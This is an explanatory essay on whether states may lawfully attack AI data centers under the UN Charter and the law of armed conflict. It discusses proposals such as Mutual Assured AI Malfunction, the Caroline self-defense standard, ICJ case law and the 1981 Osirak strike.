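# The legality of attacking AI data centers under international law

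## The two bodies of law that govern an attack on a data center

To be lawful, an attack on a facility where another state or a private company is training a dangerous AI model must satisfy two separate bodies of international law. The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) governs when a state may resort to force, and its main text is the Charter of the United Nations. The law of armed conflict (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law) governs how the parties may fight once fighting has begun, including what they may target and how much harm to civilians they may cause.

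In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Some strategists and AI safety advocates have in mind a different kind of attack, made in peacetime to stop an AI project before it succeeds.

### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. An AI data center differs mainly in its hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes massive facilities of specialized chips that supply the computing power to train, enhance and deploy advanced models (CNAS 2025). The largest sites draw around a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the pumps and chillers matter as much as the chips. An attacker could therefore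 stop the machines by hitting only the substation, the cooling plant or the fiber-optic lines.

The size of these data centers makes them conspicuous. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, predicts that the new "digital megacampuses" will become high-value strategic targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival.

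Both bodies of law have tests that depend on what an attack would accomplish, and an attack while a model is being trained has different effects from one after training. Training takes weeks or months of computation, usually on many thousands of chips working in step. It produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer can copy and store anywhere. A bomb that falls during training interrupts the run, though the developer may resume from the last saved copy on other chips. The finished model can run in many buildings at once. A bomb that falls after training destroys machines but leaves the model intact if a copy survives elsewhere.

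Most data centers also have many tenants. Cloud companies rent space on the same machines to banks, hospitals, ministries and armies. According to *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, a note on Rina Chandran's reporting for the magazine Rest of World, data centers hold vast amounts of civilian data and, increasingly, military data. Lawyers call such a facility a dual-use object, though the term is not a legal category.

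### Who has proposed attacking one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the idea of attacking data centers to a wide public in a March 2023 Time article. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments and no particular country in mind. States would have to enforce it even against countries that had not joined, and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But a treaty binds only the states that join it. A country outside the agreement would not violate it by building a large computing cluster, so the states inside would need another legal basis for bombing the cluster.

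Two years later the idea had become a theory of deterrence. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), taking the name and much of the logic from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project. Since each great power can do this to the others, none can expect to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy.

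Their escalation ladder starts with espionage to learn how far a rival's project has come. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that it yields a disappointing model and nobody is sure why. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on targets such as the cooling system or a nearby power plant. After that come physical strikes on the data center, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, and they also advise states to build large data centers far from cities. International law tolerates or barely regulates spying, and bombing is plainly a use of force, but lawyers dispute how to classify much of what lies between.

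*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into separate premises and collects the reasons for and against each. The first premise is that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning that either the Communist Party falls or the country ceases to be a great power. The outcome depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, and a lead of one week would not be decisive. The premise may well explain why a government would strike, but it does not legally justify a strike. It describes a loss of power, and no state has a right to use force merely to keep a rival from growing stronger.

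It is also unclear how long a strike would delay the victim's AI development. That depends on the share of the country's chips that the attacker destroys, whether the strikes continue, whether they also reach the supply chain, and whether the victim then gives its surviving chips to its leading project. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War and propose deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Their proposal also matters legally, because a state that could protect itself through resilience has a weaker claim that it needed to use force.

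Press accounts have muddled the most recent contribution, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers what would follow for the United States and China if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, were imminent or already existed. He does not predict whether or when it will arrive. The published summary makes nine recommendations and does not mention strikes. The closest is a proposal that officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

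According to journalists, the body of the report contains more than this. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha) relays a Hong Kong newspaper's account that Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI and preventive strikes before China has one. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and another on how easy it is to bomb data centers with conventional munitions.

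Stokes's spoken remarks were narrower. At an online event on September 3, he urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Wilkins conflates the remarks with the report, attributing to the report a sentence that Stokes spoke at the event. Stokes does not call for a strike now in any of these accounts, although 观察者网 reported in its headline that the think tank proposed one.

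International law distinguishes preventive from anticipatory self-defense. Anticipatory self-defense responds to an imminent attack, and the classic test for it is the *Caroline* standard, named after a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Preventive self-defense responds to a threat that may arise later, and most states and scholars consider it unlawful. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, made a similar point in nonlegal terms, calling it the "height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centers over uses that might never come about.

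### Two tests, each of which an attack must pass

The law on the use of force begins with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. The Charter's two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Only a grave use of force counts as an armed attack. The defending state may do only what is necessary and proportionate to stop or repel the attack.

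The ban also covers threats of force, which MAIM relies on. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, declaring readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. Nuclear powers reply that they threaten force only in self-defense. That argument is harder to make for a government that promises to bomb any data center training a superintelligence, since it would be promising to act before anyone had attacked it.

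The law of armed conflict deals with the attack itself. An attacker may direct force only at military objectives, which are, roughly, objects that help the enemy's military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not carry out an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to its military advantage. This last rule is called proportionality, but in the law of self-defense the same word means that a state may use only the force that the armed attack makes necessary, so a state could comply with one rule and violate the other.

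A lawful attack must satisfy both bodies of law. The ICJ stated in the 1996 opinion that a proportionate act of self-defense must still comply with the law of armed conflict. The ICJ's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms* is a useful precedent because the case concerned commercial property. American forces had destroyed Iranian offshore oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the United States argued that Iran used them for military purposes. The Court held that the United States had not shown it was responding to an armed attack by Iran. It also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which weakened its claim that destroying them was necessary.

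The two bodies of law are separate, with one possible exception. In a 1996 opinion, the ICJ could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's very survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph, and the president's casting vote carried it. The passage gives little support to the argument that a threat to everyone's survival from superintelligence would relax the rules on targets and civilians. It concerned only nuclear weapons, and the same opinion affirmed that every use of force in self-defense must respect the law of armed conflict.

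That law also applies equally to an aggressor and to a state lawfully defending itself, so neither may attack civilians or bomb a purely civilian data center. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the argument that German occupation troops had no rights as occupiers because Germany had waged a war of aggression. Some moral philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, find this equal treatment hard to defend because it gives those who fight for an unjust cause the same permissions as those who resist them. The usual practical answer is that nearly every government believes, or claims, that its cause is just, so if the rules protected only the just side, each side would feel free to ignore them.

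The second test can apply even if the two states were at peace before the strike. The 1949 Geneva Conventions apply to any armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies that it is at war, and on the prevailing view any use of armed force between states is enough to create one. A committee of the International Law Association argued in 2010 that the fighting must reach some intensity. That view could matter for a single act of sabotage, but it would probably make little difference for an air raid on a gigawatt campus, especially if the attacked state shot back.

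### Where the rules come from

The UN Charter binds all 193 member states. The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Several of the states most likely to attack a data center, or to have one attacked, never joined the protocol.

| State | Party to Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|
| United States | No (signed in 1977, never ratified) |
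| China | Yes (1983) |
| Russia | Yes (the Soviet Union ratified in 1989) |
| Ukraine | Yes (1990) |
| Israel | No (never signed) |
| Iran | No (signed in 1977, never ratified) |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes (1983) |
| Bahrain | Yes (1986) |

The Protocol therefore applies between Russia and Ukraine. As a treaty, it does not govern an American strike on China or an Iranian strike on the Emirates, because one state in each pair is not a party to it. Customary law fills most of the gap. It binds states through general practice accepted as law, without any treaty, and it includes the duty to attack only military objectives and the ban on excessive civilian harm. The exact content of these rules is open to argument. The United States, for example, takes a broader view than most states of when an enemy's economic assets become lawful targets, and that disagreement directly affects data centers.

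Lawyers also cite military manuals and expert manuals when they argue about customary law, though neither kind binds anyone as a treaty does. Military manuals, such as the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, record how one government reads the rules and what it tells its forces to do. Expert manuals record what a group of specialists, speaking for themselves, could agree on. The best known in this area is the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations, which is relevant to the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder.

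Since the two tests are independent, an attack on a data center can come out in four ways:

1. Lawful on both counts: a country under invasion bombs a remote data center that the invader's army uses to choose its targets, and expects little civilian harm.
2. Lawful resort to force, unlawful attack: the same country bombs a data center that serves only the invader's hospitals and banks.
3. Unlawful resort to force, lawful attack: the invader destroys a data center inside its victim's military headquarters, again with little expected harm to civilians.
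4. Unlawful on both counts: a state at peace bombs a rival's commercial data center, which serves no armed force, because a model in training there might become dangerous in a few years.

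## Self-defense before an attack: the Caroline standard and Article 51

A state that bombs a data center to stop a training run uses force before anyone has attacked that state. It can claim self-defense only if the right to self-defense exists before an attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and about how far in advance a state may act. They usually begin with the Caroline, a steamboat that British forces burned in 1837.

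### The destruction of the *Caroline*

In December 1837 Britain was putting down a rebellion in its Canadian colonies. A band of armed men, many of them Americans, had seized Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer of forty-five tons, ferried men and munitions to them from the New York shore. The United States government had tried to keep its citizens out of the rebellion but largely failed.

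On December 29 the local British commander, Colonel McNab, saw what the ship was doing and decided to destroy her at the island, which was British territory. By nightfall she had returned to Schlosser, in New York, with twenty-three people aboard who could not find beds in town. McNab sent his men across anyway. They set the ship on fire and towed her into the current above Niagara Falls. An American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid. Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, counts two dead, but Green, in *Docking the Caroline*, doubts the second, a cabin boy called Little Billy, because none of the crew mentioned him in their testimony.

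President Van Buren called the raid an outrage, and the two governments exchanged a few letters. The matter then rested until November 1840, when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, for murder and arson. Britain protested that the raid had been an official act for which no individual could be held responsible in court. The court eventually found McLeod not guilty on the evidence. Daniel Webster, the new Secretary of State, replied to the protest on April 24, 1841, in a letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington. Webster wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

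Webster sent the passage again in July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, the British envoy sent to settle this and other disputes. Ashburton replied the next day that they fully agreed on the principles of law, and he repeated Webster's phrase more than once. But he thought the facts met the test as well as those of any similar case in history. The two governments thus accepted the same standard but disagreed about whether the raid met it.

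### What Webster asked Britain to prove

Webster's letter goes on well past the famous phrase, and the rest of the passage makes its meaning clearer. Britain would have to show that:

1. the need to use force was instant, so that the raiders could not even have waited for daylight;
2. the need was overwhelming, a "clear and absolute necessity", since the raid took place on the soil of a country at peace;
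3. Britain had no choice of means, because it would have been useless to warn the people on board, and not enough to seize the ship and hold her;
4. it had no moment for deliberation;
5. its men did nothing unreasonable or excessive once they had crossed the river.

Together, the first four points are what lawyers now call necessity, and the last is the source of the requirement that self-defense be proportionate. Webster also put the burden of proving all this on the government that had used force.

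The adjectives in Webster's formula describe the need to act, not the attack. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, notes that a British attorney general quoted Webster in a 2017 speech as if he had written of an instant attack. If the attack must be instant, a state has to wait until the enemy is about to strike, but if only the need to act must be instant, the state may be able to strike weeks ahead, provided that it would lose its only chance by waiting. Much of the modern loosening of imminence depends on the second reading.

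### Whether the formula was ever a rule on anticipatory force

The British lawyer Robert Jennings wrote in 1938 that the *Caroline* case had turned self-defense from a political excuse into a legal doctrine, and textbooks repeated this claim for generations. Closer study has since weakened the case's authority.

The Caroline incident may not have involved anticipatory self-defense. Some writers hold that the rebels on Navy Island had not yet attacked, but in Kearley's account they were already using the island as a base against the mainland. O'Meara favors the view, taken from Craig Forcese's book on the raid, that Britain was responding to an attack already under way. If so, Webster and Ashburton were arguing about where a state may fight back.

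Kearley thinks Webster meant the formula for a narrow situation, in which a state uses force in peacetime on the territory of another state that has done it no wrong but cannot stop people there from mounting attacks. An 1848 edition of Webster's papers prints the July letter under the heading "Inviolability of National Territory". By Kearley's count, treatise writers kept to this reading for a century, and none turned the formula into a rule for all self-defense until the 1960s. He adds that the general rule leads to absurd results, since a country would have to prove an overwhelming need before shooting back at an enemy that had invaded its empty borderlands.

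The formula also did not match what governments were doing. Green's examples include Britain's own attack on Copenhagen in 1807, which it launched for fear that Napoleon would use Denmark against it, and the American occupation of Spanish towns in Florida ten years later. Neither would have passed Webster's test. Letters between two governments could hardly have bound all the others, and Ashburton may have accepted the wording mainly to end a quarrel. Occelli's *"Sinking" the Caroline* concludes that the letters created no real requirement of imminence and that the doctrine is obsolete.

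Green accepts much of this but thinks it beside the point, because customary law depends on how states have used the formula since. The Nuremberg tribunal, applying the law as it stood before the UN Charter, relied on the formula to reject Germany's plea that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The tribunal found that no landing was imminent. In 1981, Britain used Webster's adjectives to condemn Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Green concludes that the formula remains a very useful guide to today's customary law but is not itself that law. That seems about right. Governments still use Webster's words to justify or condemn early strikes, though the words don't bind them.

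### Articles 2(4) and 51

In Webster's day a government needed no legal justification for going to war, so the plea of self-defense mattered mostly for raids in peacetime. The United Nations Charter of 1945 changed this by requiring a justification for any use of force between states. Article 2(4) bans force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". Most lawyers think this last phrase rules out the argument that a quick raid is legal because it takes no territory and topples no government.

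Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, states have an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defense on the condition that "an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means that other states may come to the victim's aid. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and members must immediately report to the Council any action they take in self-defense.

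Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that an imminent attack does not suffice under Article 51. The word "if" in "if an armed attack occurs" states a condition, and the drafters would have had no reason to mention an armed attack if something less would do. Articles 39 and 42 support this reading. They allow the Security Council to act against a mere threat to the peace, which suggests that the Council is meant to deal with threats, while states may respond to attacks themselves.

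Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that the Charter left the older right of self-defense intact, including the right to act against imminent danger. Article 51 calls the right "inherent", which must refer to something that existed before 1945, and provides that nothing in the Charter shall impair it. The equally authentic French text refers to a member that is the object of an armed attack (*est l'objet d'une agression armée*), which a state can arguably be before the first shot. But Bowett's argument works only if customary law in 1945 allowed anticipatory self-defense, and the usual evidence that it did is the *Caroline* incident.

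Neither reading is absurd, and interpreters of a treaty also consider how its parties have behaved since, so the debate now focuses on what governments do and say.

### Three positions on when the right begins

**An attack must have begun.** Scholars such as Olivier Corten and Mary Ellen O'Connell still hold Kunz's view, as do many governments. Apart from the text of Article 51, their best argument is that an attack that has not happened may never happen. Lubell (2014) does not share their view, but he notes in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* that commanders can call back troops who are marching on a border and can rescind an order to fire at the last moment. A state that acts on a prediction may therefore start a war that nobody else was going to start. Outsiders can also check whether an attack has occurred far more easily than whether one was coming.

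If a state may defend itself only after an attack begins, it has to absorb the first blow. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein tries to reduce this problem by treating an attack as having begun once the attacker sets out on "an apparently irreversible course of action". He would have allowed the United States to sink the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor. Lubell doubts that this position is separate from both the strict rule and anticipatory self-defense. Once a missile is in flight and nobody can abort it, the attack has begun, as even Kunz could agree. But a fleet can turn around, so a state that sinks one on its way to attack is acting in anticipation.

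**An imminent attack suffices.** O'Meara finds that most scholars now accept, in some form, a right of self-defense against an imminent attack. The United States, Britain and Australia assert it openly, and Israel, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Turkey and Iran have each asserted or recognized it in recent years. The main reason, given by Rosalyn Higgins, later president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), is that the law should not require a state to accept its fate passively before it may defend itself. This reason has grown stronger as weapons have become able to destroy a state's means of responding. Supporters also cite June 1967, when Israel struck first and, on one reading of the debates, most governments believed it faced an imminent attack. Other scholars read those events differently.

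This view is less settled as law than its popularity suggests. Tom Ruys surveyed state practice up to 2010 and found that a large group of states had consistently opposed the idea, so that no general right had formed. O'Meara updated the survey twelve years later and still called the practice inconclusive.

Kofi Annan, the United Nations Secretary-General, was more confident, writing in his March 2005 report *In Larger Freedom* that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats and that "lawyers have long recognized" as much. A panel of eminent persons had told him the same the year before. But a Secretary-General cannot make law, and two paragraphs earlier Annan had listed this question among those that deeply divided UN members. World leaders meeting at the UN that September did not adopt his statement and affirmed only that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats.

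**A grave emerging threat is enough to justify self-defense.** The George W. Bush administration took this position in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks. Lawyers used to judge whether an attack was imminent by looking for a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces. The strategy argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such sign and might use weapons of mass destruction. The United States would therefore act against them "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where they would attack. The strategy called this preemption, but most lawyers would now call it preventive self-defense. Apart from the United States, only Israel has supported it in practice.

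The strongest form of the argument compares expected deaths, and it implies that a government needs less evidence to strike when the feared attack is larger. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 people whether or not the enemy was really going to attack, and the attack it prevents would kill 10,000. On average, the strike saves lives if the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. If the attack would kill 10 million, that threshold falls to 0.01 percent.

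Critics warn that under this calculation any suspicion could justify a strike if the feared harm is large enough, and that the state that wants to strike makes all the estimates. By this reasoning, each nuclear power could justify bombing every other. Lubell adds that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, so the probabilities are least reliable in the cases for which governments want this doctrine. He allows that a government might reasonably require less certainty for a graver attack, such as 80 percent for a nuclear attack and 95 percent for an ordinary one, but only if it has identified a specific attack.

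Governments have mostly sided with the critics. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents over half the world's states, has explicitly rejected preventive self-defense, and so has Britain. A 2016 US legal report tied anticipatory action to imminent attacks, which O'Meara reads as implicitly dropping the 2002 claim. Annan answered that latent threats are a matter for the Security Council, which may use force preventively. It should first consider how serious the threat is, what the force is for, whether milder means might work, whether the response is proportionate and whether it is likely to succeed. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, so governments worried about one of those five, or one of their allies, find this answer unsatisfying.

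### What the International Court of Justice has decided

The ICJ has never ruled on anticipatory self-defense, though it has had three notable chances to say something near the subject.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States defended its support for the contra rebels as collective self-defense of El Salvador, where Nicaragua had been helping to arm an insurgency. The judgment established the rule that an armed attack must be a grave use of force. A state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border on a large enough scale, but not if it only supplies weapons to rebels, so the United States had no armed attack to respond to. The Court expressed no view on whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack, because neither party had raised the issue.

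The gravity threshold must apply to threatened attacks too, since a state can hardly have more right to respond to a minor raid before it happens than after. Lubell would set a higher threshold for anticipatory action because its advocates nearly always base their case on the threat of a devastating or fatal blow.

In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court rejected the American self-defense claim largely for lack of proof. The United States had acted after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged one of its frigates, and it had to prove that Iran was responsible. The Court found the evidence about the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive. It did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. But it found the second American operation, in which US forces also fought the Iranian navy, disproportionate to a mine strike that had sunk no ship and killed no one.

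In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda had sent troops deep into the Congo and claimed self-defense against rebels based there. The Court again declined to rule on imminent attacks, because Uganda insisted that it was responding to attacks that had already happened. But the Court held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force "to protect perceived security interests" beyond the article's terms. Ruys and O'Meara read this as an implicit rejection of preventive self-defense. Their inference is fair, and the holding is the closest the Court has come to ruling on the doctrine of 2002.

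### How imminence became a question of context

In ordinary English an imminent event is one that is about to happen. In 2006 a group of British lawyers, in the Chatham House Principles, added other considerations to the timing of the attack, such as its gravity, the attacker's capability and any record of earlier attacks. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, produced the most influential list in 2012, after detailed discussions with officials from several governments. In deciding whether an attack is imminent, he wrote, a state should consider all the circumstances, including:

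- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do;
- whether the state is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups and other armed groups that are not states. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen in Syria who the government said was planning and directing imminent attacks on the United Kingdom. Bethlehem's list soon became government policy. The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, adopted it in a speech in April 2016. The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, followed in January 2017, and the Australian attorney general, George Brandis, that April.

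Elizabeth Wilmshurst and Michael Wood, both former legal advisers at the British Foreign Office, were among the critics of Bethlehem's principles. The list does not weight its factors, so two governments could apply it to the same facts and disagree. O'Meara also points out that three states cannot make customary law for the rest, and that it is unclear whether they would apply factors designed for terrorist groups to an attack by another state. That doubt is an obstacle for a government that wanted to use the list to justify attacking a rival power's data centers.

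Bethlehem's last factor contains the "last window of opportunity" test, which several scholars had already proposed and which the *Tallinn Manual* also adopts. The test is whether a state that does not act now can reasonably expect to be unable to defend itself when the attack comes. The date of the attack is not decisive, although it still affects when the window closes. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the ICJ similarly held that a danger could be imminent even if it lay far in the future, so long as it was certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying that reasoning to war, since the case concerned environmental harm that scientists could measure, and nobody can measure a foreign government's intentions.

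Lubell's main objection is that it is unclear what the state must stop before the window closes. It could be an attack already in preparation or only a plan to attack. The window could also close when the enemy acquires a weapon, or simply on the last day bombers could still destroy it. On that last reading, the test permits nearly everything the 2002 strategy did, because a hostile country that is building up its defenses is always about to become harder to hit. Lubell thinks that describing such a strike as a response to an imminent attack pays lip service to the imminence requirement, and that it would be more honest to propose abolishing it.

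O'Meara defends the test, but on conditions that answer much of this. The state must have positively identified a future armed attack, and force must be the only reasonable way left to prevent it. Latent threats do not count, however grave. Once a state has met these conditions, he argues, imminence adds no further requirement, because asking whether an attack is imminent means asking whether it is necessary to use force now. Lubell would keep imminence as a requirement separate from necessity because it is the safeguard against long-range guesses. Marko Milanovic takes a position in between, that an attack is imminent when the attacker has committed itself to a course it will not abandon unless someone intervenes.

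These writers disagree about how long before an attack a state may act in self-defense, but they agree that somebody must have actually planned the attack. General hostility does not amount to a plan, so a state claiming self-defense against an unfinished AI system will have to argue that an attack has been planned.

### Necessity, proportionality, reporting and proof

The remaining rules apply to every act of self-defense, before or after an attack.

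Necessity means that a state may use force only if it has no peaceful alternative that is practical and likely to work. It must have tried peaceful measures without success, or be able to show that they would not stop the attack or that there was no time for them. Force may be one part of a response that also includes sanctions and diplomacy. A state that has already suffered an attack must also respond within a reasonable time, or its response starts to look like revenge.

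Webster's test for proportionality was that an act of self-defense must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". Proportionate force is therefore the force needed to end the attack, which may sometimes be more than the attacker used. In *Oil Platforms*, though, the Court also compared the size of the response with the size of the injury. In an anticipatory strike there is no injury to compare, so the state has to weigh its force against the attack it expects. If it overestimates that attack, it will also overestimate the force it may use.

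A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the Security Council immediately. Britain did so after the Khan strike, in a letter of September 7, 2015, that invoked both the defense of the United Kingdom against imminent attack and the collective defense of Iraq. Failing to report does not by itself make the force unlawful, but in *Nicaragua* the Court treated the absence of a report as a possible sign that the United States had not believed it was acting in self-defense. Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with this duty because a government cannot both report an operation and deny it.

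The burden of proof lies on the state that claims self-defense, as Webster insisted and the Court held in *Oil Platforms*. The standard of proof is less settled. Many writers ask for clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a bare probability but less than a criminal court requires. In *Armed Activities* the Court gave no weight to Uganda's unsigned and unauthenticated internal documents, or to statements by its own politicians. Proving an attack that has not happened is harder still. A European Union mission that investigated the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia found that Russian troops near the border may have posed an abstract danger, but that the evidence did not show an imminent Russian attack.

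### A fleet preparing to sail

Suppose an island republic's larger neighbor across a strait claims the island and starts to build a fleet of troop transports. The republic has missiles that can reach the shipyard and the harbor.

| What the neighbor is doing | If an attack must have begun | If an imminent attack suffices | If a grave emerging threat suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building transports that will be ready in two years | May not strike | May not strike | May strike, if the threat is grave enough |
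| Holding exercises with the finished fleet; no known plan to invade | May not strike | May not strike | May strike |
| Loading troops, under an intercepted order to land in three days | May not strike | May strike | May strike |
| Sailing toward the island | Disputed: Dinstein would allow a strike; on a stricter view the ships can still turn back | May strike | May strike |
| Firing on the island | May strike | May strike | May strike |

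These answers assume that the republic has no peaceful alternative to striking. If the neighbor sincerely offers to unload the ships in return for talks, a strike would be unlawful under all three positions.

The last-window test changes the answers in the middle of the table. Suppose the republic's missiles can hit ships in harbor but not at sea, and it intercepts its neighbor's firm order to invade in a month. Its window closes when the fleet sails. O'Meara's reading could allow it to strike the ships in harbor before then, if nothing short of force would stop the invasion. Lubell would ask what diplomacy might achieve in a month, and whether the republic could be sure that the neighbor would carry out an order it had that long to cancel.

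Suppose instead that the neighbor has no plan to invade but is installing air defenses around the shipyard that will stop any missile once they are working. This is also a last window, because the republic will never again be able to destroy the fleet so easily. O'Meara and Lubell would both still reject a strike, because a closing window is not enough to justify one. The republic has no attack to point to, only the neighbor's capability and claim to the island. Annan would also reject a strike and would send the republic to the Security Council.

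If the republic can lawfully strike, it may sink the transports, but it may bomb the neighbor's capital only if nothing less would stop the invasion. It must report the strike to the Security Council immediately, and if another government doubts its account, it will have to produce the intercepted order.

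## How strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran were judged

No government is known to have bombed a data center to stop an AI model, but governments have bombed nuclear sites to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. It attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026, both times with the United States. In every case the attacker struck before its enemy had a nuclear weapon. The reactions of other governments, UN bodies and lawyers show how the rules on self-defense work when the feared attack is still some way off.

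### Iraq, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft wrecked a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq called it Tamuz-1, but most writers call it Osirak. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and had accepted safeguards, the inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that inspectors had last examined the French fuel that January and found none missing. He acknowledged that Iraq could in theory have removed the highly enriched fuel, or surrounded the reactor's core with natural uranium to make plutonium, perhaps enough for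 one bomb a year. He thought inspectors would have noticed either. Israel also claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory forty meters below the reactor, a depth it later corrected to four. Eklund replied that the inspectors knew the space well and that it was a vault for the machinery that moved the control rods.

Israel defended the raid at once in a letter to the Council, as Chachko recounts in *The Al-Kibar Strike* (2018). It wrote that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel, and that it had to act before the reactor started up because bombing a running reactor would have spread radioactive fallout. It also said it had chosen a Sunday, when the foreign experts would be away, and that none of them had been harmed. In fact, the French technician had died. The letter ended with a pledge never to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against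 Israelis. This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin.

In the Council, Ambassador Yehuda Blum criticized the safeguards, saying that Iraq could reject inspectors it disliked, knew in advance when they were coming, and had to show them only what it had declared. He also asked why a country rich in oil had insisted on weapons-grade fuel after being offered a less dangerous kind. Iraq, he said, had considered itself at war with Israel for three decades and had refused even to sign an armistice. He called it absurd to apply the *Caroline* standard, a rule from before Hiroshima, to a state facing nuclear destruction.

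Blum quoted Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), who had written that it would be a travesty to make a state wait for the first and perhaps fatal blow. An Iraqi diplomat then read out the whole passage, including conditions that Blum had left out. The United Nations had to have failed to act adequately or in time, and the attack had to have become "manifestly imminent". Waldock named the strict doctrine of the *Caroline* as the test. He supported anticipatory self-defense, but Blum used his words to defend a preventive strike.

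All fifteen members of the Council voted on June 19 to condemn Israel. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the Council called the raid a "clear violation of the Charter" and told Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in the future. It recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and to redress for the damage, and it asked Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on the American veto.

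The resolution is weaker authority on why the raid was unlawful. The Council quoted Article 2(4) but never mentioned self-defense, so it did not say whether a state must wait for an attack to begin. Its members gave different reasons. Mexico and Uganda argued that no armed attack had occurred, and Mexico added that the Charter had abolished preventive war. Britain relied on Webster's formula. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States had found a violation because Israel "failed to exhaust peaceful means". On her reasoning, a raid on the same reactor after diplomacy had failed might have been lawful.

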